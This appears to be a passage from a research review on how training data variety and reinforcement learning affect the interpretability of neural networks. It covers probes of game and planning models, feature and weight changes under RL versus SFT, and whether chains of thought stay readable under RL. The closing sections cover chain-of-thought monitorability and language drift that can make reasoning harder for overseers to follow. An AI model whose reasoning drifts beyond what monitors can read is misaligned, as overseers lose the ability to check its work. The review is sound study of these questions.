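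Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, compared kinds of chess game more directly. They trained networks of one design on different collections and fitted linear probes for the board:

| Training games | Number | Accuracy on all squares | Accuracy on squares with pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| High-quality human games | 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% |
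| Random legal moves | 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Stockfish against other engines | 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| Human games from Lichess | 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% |

With 500,000 games each, the board was easier to read from the network trained on human games than from the one trained on random games, the reverse of the Othello result. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million raised accuracy by 11 points, more than the six-point gap between human and random games.

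Balogh and Jelasity tested each probe on the same kind of games that its network had learned from, which probably favoured the networks trained on human games. Random games average 97 moves, compared with 75 in the smaller human collection, and the probes become less accurate as a game goes on. A fairer test would use the same positions for every network. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, includes a set of random games for testing networks on positions outside the range of human play.

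Balogh and Jelasity also had a program play against each network, choosing legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. A network failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The network trained on Lichess games failed in a little under 40% of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The network trained on 10 million random games failed in 97% of games even when they began with openings from its training data, though in over half of these it had only misjudged the end of the game. Training on varied data therefore didn't make the network learn the rules reliably either.

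The probed board also seemed to have little influence on the moves. In one test, about four fifths of the Lichess network's illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read from it. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Karvonen's successful edits. Karvonen edited single layers of a smaller, eight-layer network. After an edit to layer 5, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. The networks may use the board in their middle layers and no longer need it by the last one.

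### Shortest routes and random routes

A network can nearly always predict a legal move without knowing the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Players keep going until the board is full, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks any of the seven columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

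Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify the continuations that are legal in only one of them. The team applied these tests to networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Some were trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random routes.

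| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats the same position alike | Recognises continuations that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The probe scores differ by only eight points, but the stricter tests show a much larger gap. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random detours, the network trained on random routes still produced valid routes every time, while the other two networks did so less than a tenth of the time.

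Network size and data quantity are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the network trained on random routes and the one trained on shortest routes. The random-route network was about 17 times larger and had about 30 times as much data. The network trained with altered street lengths was also that large, and it had over ten times as much data as the shortest-route network, but it did about as badly.

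Vafa and colleagues also retested the two Othello networks. When two openings led to the same board, the network trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games almost never did. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random games would contain every kind of move, "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

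These behavioural tests affect how far people can trust an interpretation. The shortest-route network usually allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place, even though a probe could find the taxi's location in the network 91% of the time. A researcher who concluded from the probe that the network tracks where the taxi is would often predict its behaviour wrongly.

### Equal amounts of planning data

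In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a language model, Gemma 2, on equal numbers of plans for stacking blocks or delivering packages. Some copies learned from the best plans a conventional planning program could find. Others learned from random walks, in which each step was a random legal action and the final state became the goal. The rest learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier state.

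The output test asked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one:

| Training plans | Passed, blocks | Passed, packages | Goals reached with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Best plans | 9% | 4% | 59% |

The copies trained on random walks were by far the most accurate at predicting which actions were legal. But linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in all the copies, including those trained on the best plans. Imitating the best plan doesn't require a copy to give other legal actions a high probability, even if it represents them as legal. Varied training therefore hardly affected how interpretable the models were, as measured by the probes.

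The walks without repeated states covered more situations than the ordinary walks, but the copies trained on them did worse on the output test. Emami and colleagues suggest this is because forbidding a return to an earlier state also removes legal actions from the training data. Covering many situations and covering many actions in each are therefore different kinds of variety, and scores on this test depend mainly on the second.

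The last column of the table shows the drawback of aimless data. The training problems had three to five blocks. On problems with six, the copies trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, although 72% of their plans contained only legal actions.

### Random play is not experience

The networks trained on random games learned by imitating play that had no purpose, not by imitating people or learning from reward. The Othello, taxi and planning studies can therefore help show the effects of coverage, but not of learning from experience. Only the CoinRun agents learned from reward, and that study had no human data to compare them with.

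These studies also mostly looked for concepts that random data teaches well, such as the position of the pieces or which actions are legal. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the current board is a good candidate for a concept that many learners would share, because it summarises everything in a long list of moves that affects which moves are legal next. Recognising a fork helps to predict a player who wants to win pieces, but not one who moves at random, so training on random games does little to make a network represent forks. More variety might therefore make the rules of a game easier to find in a network, but not its strategy.

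In self-play, a system tries to win but also explores somewhat, and it isn't obvious how varied its games are. AlphaZero varied its first moves more than top human players do, but by Schut and colleagues' count, its positions were only about as varied as those in grandmasters' games. Self-play may therefore be little more varied than human play.

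## What does reinforcement learning change inside a language model trained on human text?

AlphaZero started from random weights and learned every concept in its network through self-play. A language model already represents human concepts such as negation, addition and doubt when reinforcement learning (RL) begins, because it has been trained on human writing. The question is how far RL moves the model away from those concepts.

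The size of that change doesn't determine its effect on interpretability. A model that gains thousands of features people can easily name may be easier to interpret than one that gains a single feature nobody can explain. Researchers have mostly measured the size of the change and only occasionally checked whether people can understand the result.

The training rules suggest that RL should change a model less than SFT does. Jiang and colleagues treat SFT as a special case of RL in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the example answer exactly. The reward is 1/π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model would write that answer. It is 2 for an answer the model would write half the time, and a million for one it would write once in a million attempts. SFT can therefore pull a model towards answers it would almost never give. In ordinary RL, the model has to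 write an answer before training can reinforce it, so training mostly strengthens what the model already does.

### Models that imitate another model's reasoning

Some studies of "reasoning models" use models that were fine-tuned on another model's reasoning rather than trained by RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 largely by RL, then used SFT to train smaller models on reasoning that R1 had written. The smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, never received a reward; "distill" means that one model learned to imitate another. People often group them with RL-trained models because they reason at length and check their own work, as R1 does.

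Comparing a distilled model with its base therefore shows the effect of imitating R1. Some of the differences may come from R1's own RL, but the comparison can't separate those from differences that come from other aspects of R1's behavior.

### One base model trained in two ways

Shi and colleagues trained their own models instead of using ready-made ones. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained an RL version and an SFT version of each on the same 47,000 maths problems. In RL, the model wrote eight attempts at each problem and earned a reward when the final answer was right. In SFT, it imitated worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the SFT versions are distilled models too. The study compares learning from a model's own attempts with learning from another model's text, and neither version learned from solutions written by people.

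Both kinds of training improved the models' maths, but they had different effects on other subjects:

| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (MATH500) | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

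The larger model lost most of its common-sense score under SFT and kept nearly all of it under RL. The smaller model started at 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. Its rise to 50.5% may partly come from learning how to give an answer.

To see what had changed inside, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on activations from the middle layer of each model. They measured the size of a feature's direction in each model by adding up the absolute values of its entries. If the total is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the RL model, the RL model's share of the combined total is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9.

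They also trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. For each feature, a model's share is its total divided by the sum of all three totals. Suppose a feature's total is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the RL model. If the SFT total is also 0.1, the RL model's share is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. If the SFT total is 0.9, the SFT and RL models each have a share of 0.47 and the base model has 0.05, so both kinds of training have added the feature. Two separate crosscoders couldn't show this, because nothing links the features in one to those in the other.

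Most features had a share near 0.5 in the two-model comparisons, meaning that training had kept them. SFT produced a substantial number with shares above 0.8, some of them close to 1. It also produced a noticeable number with shares close to 0, which the base model used and the SFT model had largely dropped. RL produced very few at either extreme. The three-model crosscoder showed the same pattern, as did another pair of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues show these results as histograms without counts, so readers cannot tell from them how many features each method added or removed.

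Shi and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so it can't explain why RL changed the model less than SFT did. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, might explain some of the difference, since they set it 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The text they used to train the crosscoders could also matter. Half was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, half was general text, and none came from the RL models. Features active mainly in an RL model's own style of reasoning could therefore have been too rare for the crosscoders to learn.

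The team also compared the models at five points during training. The 50 most distinctive features of the SFT model stayed largely the same from early on, while those of the RL model changed almost completely from one point to the next until near the end. The team concludes that SFT settles on its features quickly and RL keeps reorganising them. This is weaker evidence than the final comparison, because they trained a new crosscoder for each point and don't explain how they matched features across crosscoders. The RL ranking may also be unstable because, if nearly all the model's features have shares close to 0.5, tiny fluctuations will decide which ones make the top 50.

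### Features that seem to carry RL's gains to new tasks

Shi and colleagues then looked for the features that help the RL models on subjects outside maths. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and scored each feature by how much more active it was in the RL model at the last word or word fragment:

score = average of (activity in RL model − activity in base model)

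If a feature averages 2.5 in the RL model and 0.5 in the base model, its score is 2. To be kept, a feature had to reach at least 20% of the highest score on each of the five tasks. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They tested these features by setting them to zero in the RL models and to a high value in the base models. The table shows the share of the selected questions on which the answer became wrong or right:

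| Task | Became wrong in RL model (Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-7B) | Became right in base model (Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% / 21.9% | 36.3% / 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% / 24.4% | 36.0% / 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% / 23.8% | 21.2% / 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% / 44.4% | 38.0% / 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% / 20.0% | 33.3% / 40.0% |

The features had similar effects on two tasks that were not used to choose them. The base models improved without any change to their weights, so they must already have contained much of what they needed to answer.

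However, the choice of questions makes the effects look larger than they would on a full test. The RL models had answered all of these questions correctly and the base models had answered them all wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL models' scores or raise the base models' scores. If a base model switched at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three options, it would be right a third of the time. Several of the gains are larger than this, but others are smaller, and Shi and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen features.

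The study also doesn't describe what the 50 or 16 features respond to. All the tasks are multiple-choice, so the features might represent something as ordinary as the model being about to choose an option. The experiment suggests that a small set of features matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether people could understand them.

### Can an old dictionary miss new features?

An SAE trained only on the base model can miss features that appear during RL. Suppose the base model's activations vary along just two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the SAE learns both. If RL adds a signal along (0, 0, 1), the SAE's feature activations won't change, and the only sign of the new signal will be a higher reconstruction error. If the new signal lies along (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead, the SAE will represent it as more of the first feature. This is worse, because a researcher would mistake the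 new concept for a strengthening of the old one.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to solve this by training one SAE for each layer they studied on the combined activations of the starting model and every saved stage of RL. The SAE then stays fixed, so feature 4,974, for example, refers to the same direction at every stage. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so their "base" isn't strictly a base model.

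Pooling the activations makes it possible to find new features but doesn't guarantee it. The team took activations from the end of each problem, before the model began its solution, so they could have missed features that arise only in the middle of a calculation. The SAE also did not explain 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations, and 54% by the end of training. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task to test whether RL can create entirely new features, but they report no results from it.

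Among the features captured, the change was small and gradual. About ten features accounted for most of it. The largest change in any one feature was more than four times as big in the deepest layer studied as in the early layers. Reinforcement learning strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. It weakened features for connecting text and for the things a problem was about, such as its units. People can name all of these features, and most concern the layout of a solution more than its reasoning.

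### Better answers, or better-formatted answers?

The reward helps explain the emphasis on layout, because Du and colleagues rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside a special marker or box. In one of their examples, the starting model correctly gets 7 but leaves off the marker, so it gets no reward. After RL, the model does almost the same arithmetic and adds the marker.

They therefore scored answers in two ways. The strict score requires the correct number in the correct format, and the lenient score requires only the correct number. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations, to see whether steering could imitate RL:

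| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The strict score more than tripled under RL, while the lenient score rose by about three points, well within the margin of error. Steering did at least as well as RL on all three measures. Du and colleagues say steering recovered about 80% of RL's gain, although the figures in the table give slightly more than 100%. With either figure, this short run mostly taught the model how to present answers it could already find.

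Another test also suggests that RL made successful solutions more likely, but that the model could already write them. The team found 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL, when it always chose the most likely next word, and got right afterwards. When they let the model from before RL try each problem 64 times with some randomness, it solved all 29 at least once, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time.

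Longer training had a larger effect, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8% after a further 2,000 steps. The researchers also found a small set of features that the RL model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. The arithmetic features were already active when the starting model happened to solve a problem, but strengthening them in that model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. They stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade in the starting model. RL seems to have changed how long the model keeps using a feature, which strengthening the feature by a fixed amount can't reproduce.

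### Concepts that stay where they were

An SAE finds its own features, so it can't show directly whether RL has moved a known human concept. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) measured this by fitting a cone to each concept. The researchers collect the activations for many examples of a concept, such as occurrences of the word "minute", and find their average direction. The cone is centered on that direction, just wide enough to hold every example, and cut off at the shortest and longest activations. Training can turn the cone, widen or narrow it, or shift its ends.

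In one experiment, researchers tracked 18 mathematical concepts at five layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B while it learned by reinforcement learning (RL) from 500 school maths problems. Each concept's cone hardly changed in most cases. The clearest exception was "minute", whose cone narrowed from about 73 degrees on each side to about 66 in the last layer tested. In a second experiment, with a model that answers questions about pictures, RL turned the cones by up to about 13 degrees, almost entirely in the last layer.

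Tang and colleagues contrast this with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training CLIP from scratch turned the cones throughout the network. That comparison is little evidence about RL itself, because any short period of further training should change a finished model less than its original training did. The maths run was also very mild, raising the model's accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%.

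The cones are also a crude measure. The example furthest from the centre sets a cone's width, so one unusual sentence can change it. Cones for the mathematical concepts contained 93% of new examples of those concepts, but when the researchers tested equal numbers of examples with and without a concept, only 61% of those inside its cone had it. A concept could therefore become harder or easier to pick out while its cone stayed almost the same.

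### Does RL change only a few weights?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning (RL) left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the RL models were trained on fixed sets of better and worse answers, which isn't trial and error in the usual sense. Among the four trained on answers they generated themselves, the range was 68.5% to 86%. The 86% figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL for more than 8,000 steps.

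RL changed only a small number of weights, but they were spread across nearly all the layers, and the changes to each block of weights covered over 99% of its possible independent directions. Researchers therefore can't isolate RL's effects by studying one small part of the network.

The reward may not be what keeps the changes few. Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at whether the training answers resembled what the model would already write:

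| Training method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| SFT | Answers unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Close to the model's own | 81.4% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

These figures come from different models, so they aren't a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the source of the text matters more than the use of rewards. In the work of Shi and colleagues, the RL models learned from their own text and the SFT models learned from another model's, so the difference between them may partly reflect the source of the text. Training a third version by SFT on its own correct solutions would show whether trial and error also contributes.

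Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) soon questioned this count in *The Path Not Taken*, because Mukherjee and colleagues had treated any change of up to 0.00001 as no change. A weight of 0.0001 could therefore grow by 9% and still count as unchanged. Using a measure that accounts for the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but the gap is smaller for some models. SFT left 2.8% of the weights unchanged in the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When other teams later used RL to train five models from it, 36% to 54% of its weights stayed unchanged.

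Rounding explains much of what remains. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. A training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which is typically 0.000003 in RL, so the stored value would change only after around 650 steps in the same direction. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), this copy can change almost everywhere while about 99% of the stored weights stay the same from one update to the next.

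Zhu and colleagues confirmed the effect by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparently untouched weights then changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor. In its experiments, RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, and rounding hides most changes at the lower rates that work for RL. SFT tolerates larger steps, so the difference between the two methods is partly a difference in step size. This is another reason to be careful when comparing Shi and colleagues' models, whose learning rates differed 50-fold.

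Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models trained with RL from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. For one type of weight in a middle layer, any two runs shared 58% of their changed weights, compared with 43% expected by chance. RL also tended not to change the weights that contribute most to the network's existing computations, while SFT did change them. This fits the finding that RL keeps most of the base model's features.

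Different RL runs may change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the weights of separately trained RL models move in seemingly random directions, while those of SFT models move in shared directions. Du and colleagues found that the feature changes from four RL algorithms partly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.42. An explanation of what RL did to one model may therefore only partly apply to another, even if both started from the same weights.

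### Old abilities, used at new times

If RL mostly keeps the base model's abilities, its gains could come from using them at better moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base. They used a very small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Then they searched for a direction for each category that would make the base model do the same thing.

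In the combined system, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model follows along. When the two would choose different next words, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the system steers the base model in the matching direction. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On the GSM8K problems, for example, a base model with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.9%. It scored 68.1% with steering and 74.7% after RL, so steering recovered 71% of the gain from RL.

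Across four RL models and three maths tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues put the figure at 11%, though the results they list for the three tests average about 8%. The small distilled models are hard to compare with the small RL ones because they had become much better at maths. The fairest comparison is between three large models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH500:

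| Model | Training | Its own score | Steered base | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 95.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 97.5% | 66.4% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 98.3% | 66.3% | 14.3% |

Steering changed only 5–12% of the words and word fragments for the RL models. Steering in random directions made the base model worse than no steering did, and applying the right directions for randomly chosen categories recovered only 20–28%. These results are good evidence that the timing and the directions both matter.

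This result doesn't show that the base model can reason this well alone, since the RL model supplies the timing. The search may also find directions that induce a behaviour in the base model even though the model never uses those directions to produce it on its own. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right directions for distilled models.

QwQ-32B was trained with RL, but in this test it looks like a distilled model, presumably because it went through SFT first. Jiang and colleagues report that published applications increasingly combine SFT and RL, so results from models trained only by RL may not apply to the reasoning models most people use.

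Imitation can also build on what the base model represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the moments when a model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They ran a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model on the same reasoning texts. In each model, they took the difference between the average activations shortly before such moments and the overall average. The resulting directions in the two models were similar (0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

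Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it reconsider more often. Adding either model's direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model already had the representation, but only the distilled model had learned to reconsider in response to it.

This helps explain why Venhoff and colleagues recovered none of the gap on GSM8K for the same pair of models. If the later steps that turn a signal into behaviour are missing from the base model, strengthening the signal won't help. Two models can therefore share a representation but use it differently, and a probe that works equally well on both could make the change look smaller than it is.

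### Can people still interpret the changed model?

Ward and colleagues couldn't say what their direction means. It didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", it was active in many contexts unrelated to reconsidering, and the model sometimes reconsidered without it. So a feature can come from a model trained on human text, persist through further training and affect behaviour, yet have no clear meaning to people.

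New features can be much easier to name. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used crosscoders to compare distilled models with their base models. They found features specific to the distilled models, including one for noticing and correcting a possible mistake and another for checking that a solution answers the question. These models were trained by imitation rather than RL, but the results show that the amount of change is a poor guide to interpretability. SFT may add more features than RL and still leave a model that is easy to describe.

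Venhoff and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of training on this point. Another language model named each of their categories and judged whether the names were distinct and fitted new sentences. The scores were about as good for the RL models as for the distilled ones. To check the names, people wrote their own labels for one RL model's 15 categories, and 14 matched the names the language model had given. But categories this broad describe what a sentence of reasoning is doing, which a reader can often tell from the text, and reveal much less about the computation that produced it.

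None of these studies included a blind comparison in which people interpreted features from a model before and after RL. The finding that RL keeps most of the base model's features is therefore only indirect evidence that the model stays interpretable. That evidence would be stronger if people could already explain most of those features in the base model.

The evidence also comes mainly from small models and short training. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps and mostly involved formatting, while reasoning improved more slowly. Researchers running short experiments will therefore tend to find the changes that are easy to name, and the changes that matter most for interpreting a heavily trained model may come later.

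## Does a language model's written reasoning stay readable under reinforcement learning?

A chain of thought is the only part of a language model's processing that people can read without special tools. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't require the chain of thought to make sense to a reader, so if learning from experience makes models harder to interpret, the effect should be easiest to see there.

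### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the developers skipped supervised fine-tuning on example solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

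Training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts use the right format and four are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7. That score applies to every word in the attempt, so training reinforces necessary calculations, idle remarks and stray Chinese words in English sentences alike.

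R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. But the text was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The developers think it switched because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. So, at least in this respect, R1-Zero was mixing languages it had learned from people rather than inventing its own.

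The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes R1-Zero's poor readability but doesn't measure it, so it doesn't show how much less readable R1-Zero was than its base model. The base model's training text also contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

### What did it cost to make the reasoning readable?

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with a few thousand readable examples. They took correct solutions by R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. After fine-tuning on these examples, the developers returned to RL with an additional reward:

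language reward = words in the target language / all words

If 80 of 100 words are in the language of the question, the reward is 0.8.

| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After RL with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, maths | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
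| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Mathematics performance dropped sharply when the model was trained on the readable examples, and the final model still scores below R1-Zero on two of the four tests. But these figures don't isolate the effect of readability, because each training stage changed other things too. The developers attribute the drop to the small number of examples rather than their style.

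They also ran a more controlled test, training a distilled model with 7 billion weights by RL with and without the language reward. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages. The reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy. Keeping to one language therefore seems to have little or no effect on performance. However, it is a weak standard of readability, since a text can be entirely in English and make no sense.

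RL can also push a model's reasoning towards a single language rather than a mixture. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reasoning reverts to whichever language dominated the model's original training text. Someone who asks a question in a less common language may then be unable to follow the reasoning, although speakers of the dominant language could.

### The same base models, trained both ways

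R1-Zero had no matching model trained on human solutions to compare it with. Sullivan and Koller (2026) make this kind of comparison on a small scale in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, separately by SFT and by RL, on the GSM8K maths problems, which come with worked solutions. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

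To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models read each fragment without seeing the question and predicted the answer of the model that wrote it. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The last two columns of the table summarise the difference between the RL and SFT versions over all ten points. A negative number means the RL version was harder to follow.

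| Base model | Accuracy before | After RL | After SFT | Readability, RL minus SFT | The same, at matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

RL made the reasoning harder to follow in Llama and Gemma but left it about the same in Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to what Qwen could already do before RL. Its base version often gave the right answer but then kept writing new questions, which lowered its score, so about two thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways to solve the problems, and by this explanation their language changed along with their methods.

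That explanation fits the results, but it rests on only three models, one of one kind and two of the other, which differ in many other ways. The test also measures more than language, because a solution in perfect English would score badly if it left out facts from the question or saved the decisive step for the end. The readers may have found the SFT versions easier partly because GSM8K's style of solution is common in training data.

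For Llama and Gemma, models trained by RL from different seeds followed each other's reasoning less well than the SFT models did. The reasoning seems to have drifted differently in each run, so a model may not reliably interpret the reasoning of another model trained the same way.

### Does better performance require less readable text?

Sullivan and Koller back up the experiment with three theorems. They define a model's language drift as its distance from the way people write:

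drift = average over questions of Σ *P*(*z*, *y*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y*) / π(*z*, *y*)]

Here *z* is the reasoning and *y* the answer, *P* is the probability that people would write them, and π is the probability that the model would. The paper proves that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does. This shows that drift can happen but not that it will, and the proof leaves out the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

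Their third theorem is more alarming. It states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, and they take this to mean that reasoning can't be kept readable without some loss of performance. A simple case shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose 90% of people answer a question with 16, which is correct, and 10% with 15. A model that reasons exactly as people do but answers 16 in 99.9% of cases has a drift of

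0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ 0.37

If the model answers 16 in 99.9999% of cases, the drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. This drift arises because the model has stopped making a mistake that people make, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning would be wrong on a problem too hard for people, so if correct answers followed it, the words must have changed their meaning. But a model could also find a correct argument that hardly anyone would have thought of and write it in plain English. By their definition such an argument is far from human writing, yet people could read it, as they can read AlphaProof's proofs.

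### How readable are finished models?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured the readability of five reasoning models' chains of thought on hard problems the models had solved correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each chain of thought from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Average scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, although it occasionally switched to Chinese. No chain of thought scored below 2.

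In 2025, Jose reported that reasoning models, including R1, sometimes write illegible chains of thought. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, re-ran the R1 part of the experiment with the same code on a different hosting service and found much less illegibility. In both runs, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. On the original service, 20.3% of responses scored 7 or more for illegibility. On the new one, none scored above 5, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%.

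The original service had probably been running a damaged version of the model. Jose found the new results convincing and added that the grader had also marked down some text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns that AI graders detect it imperfectly.

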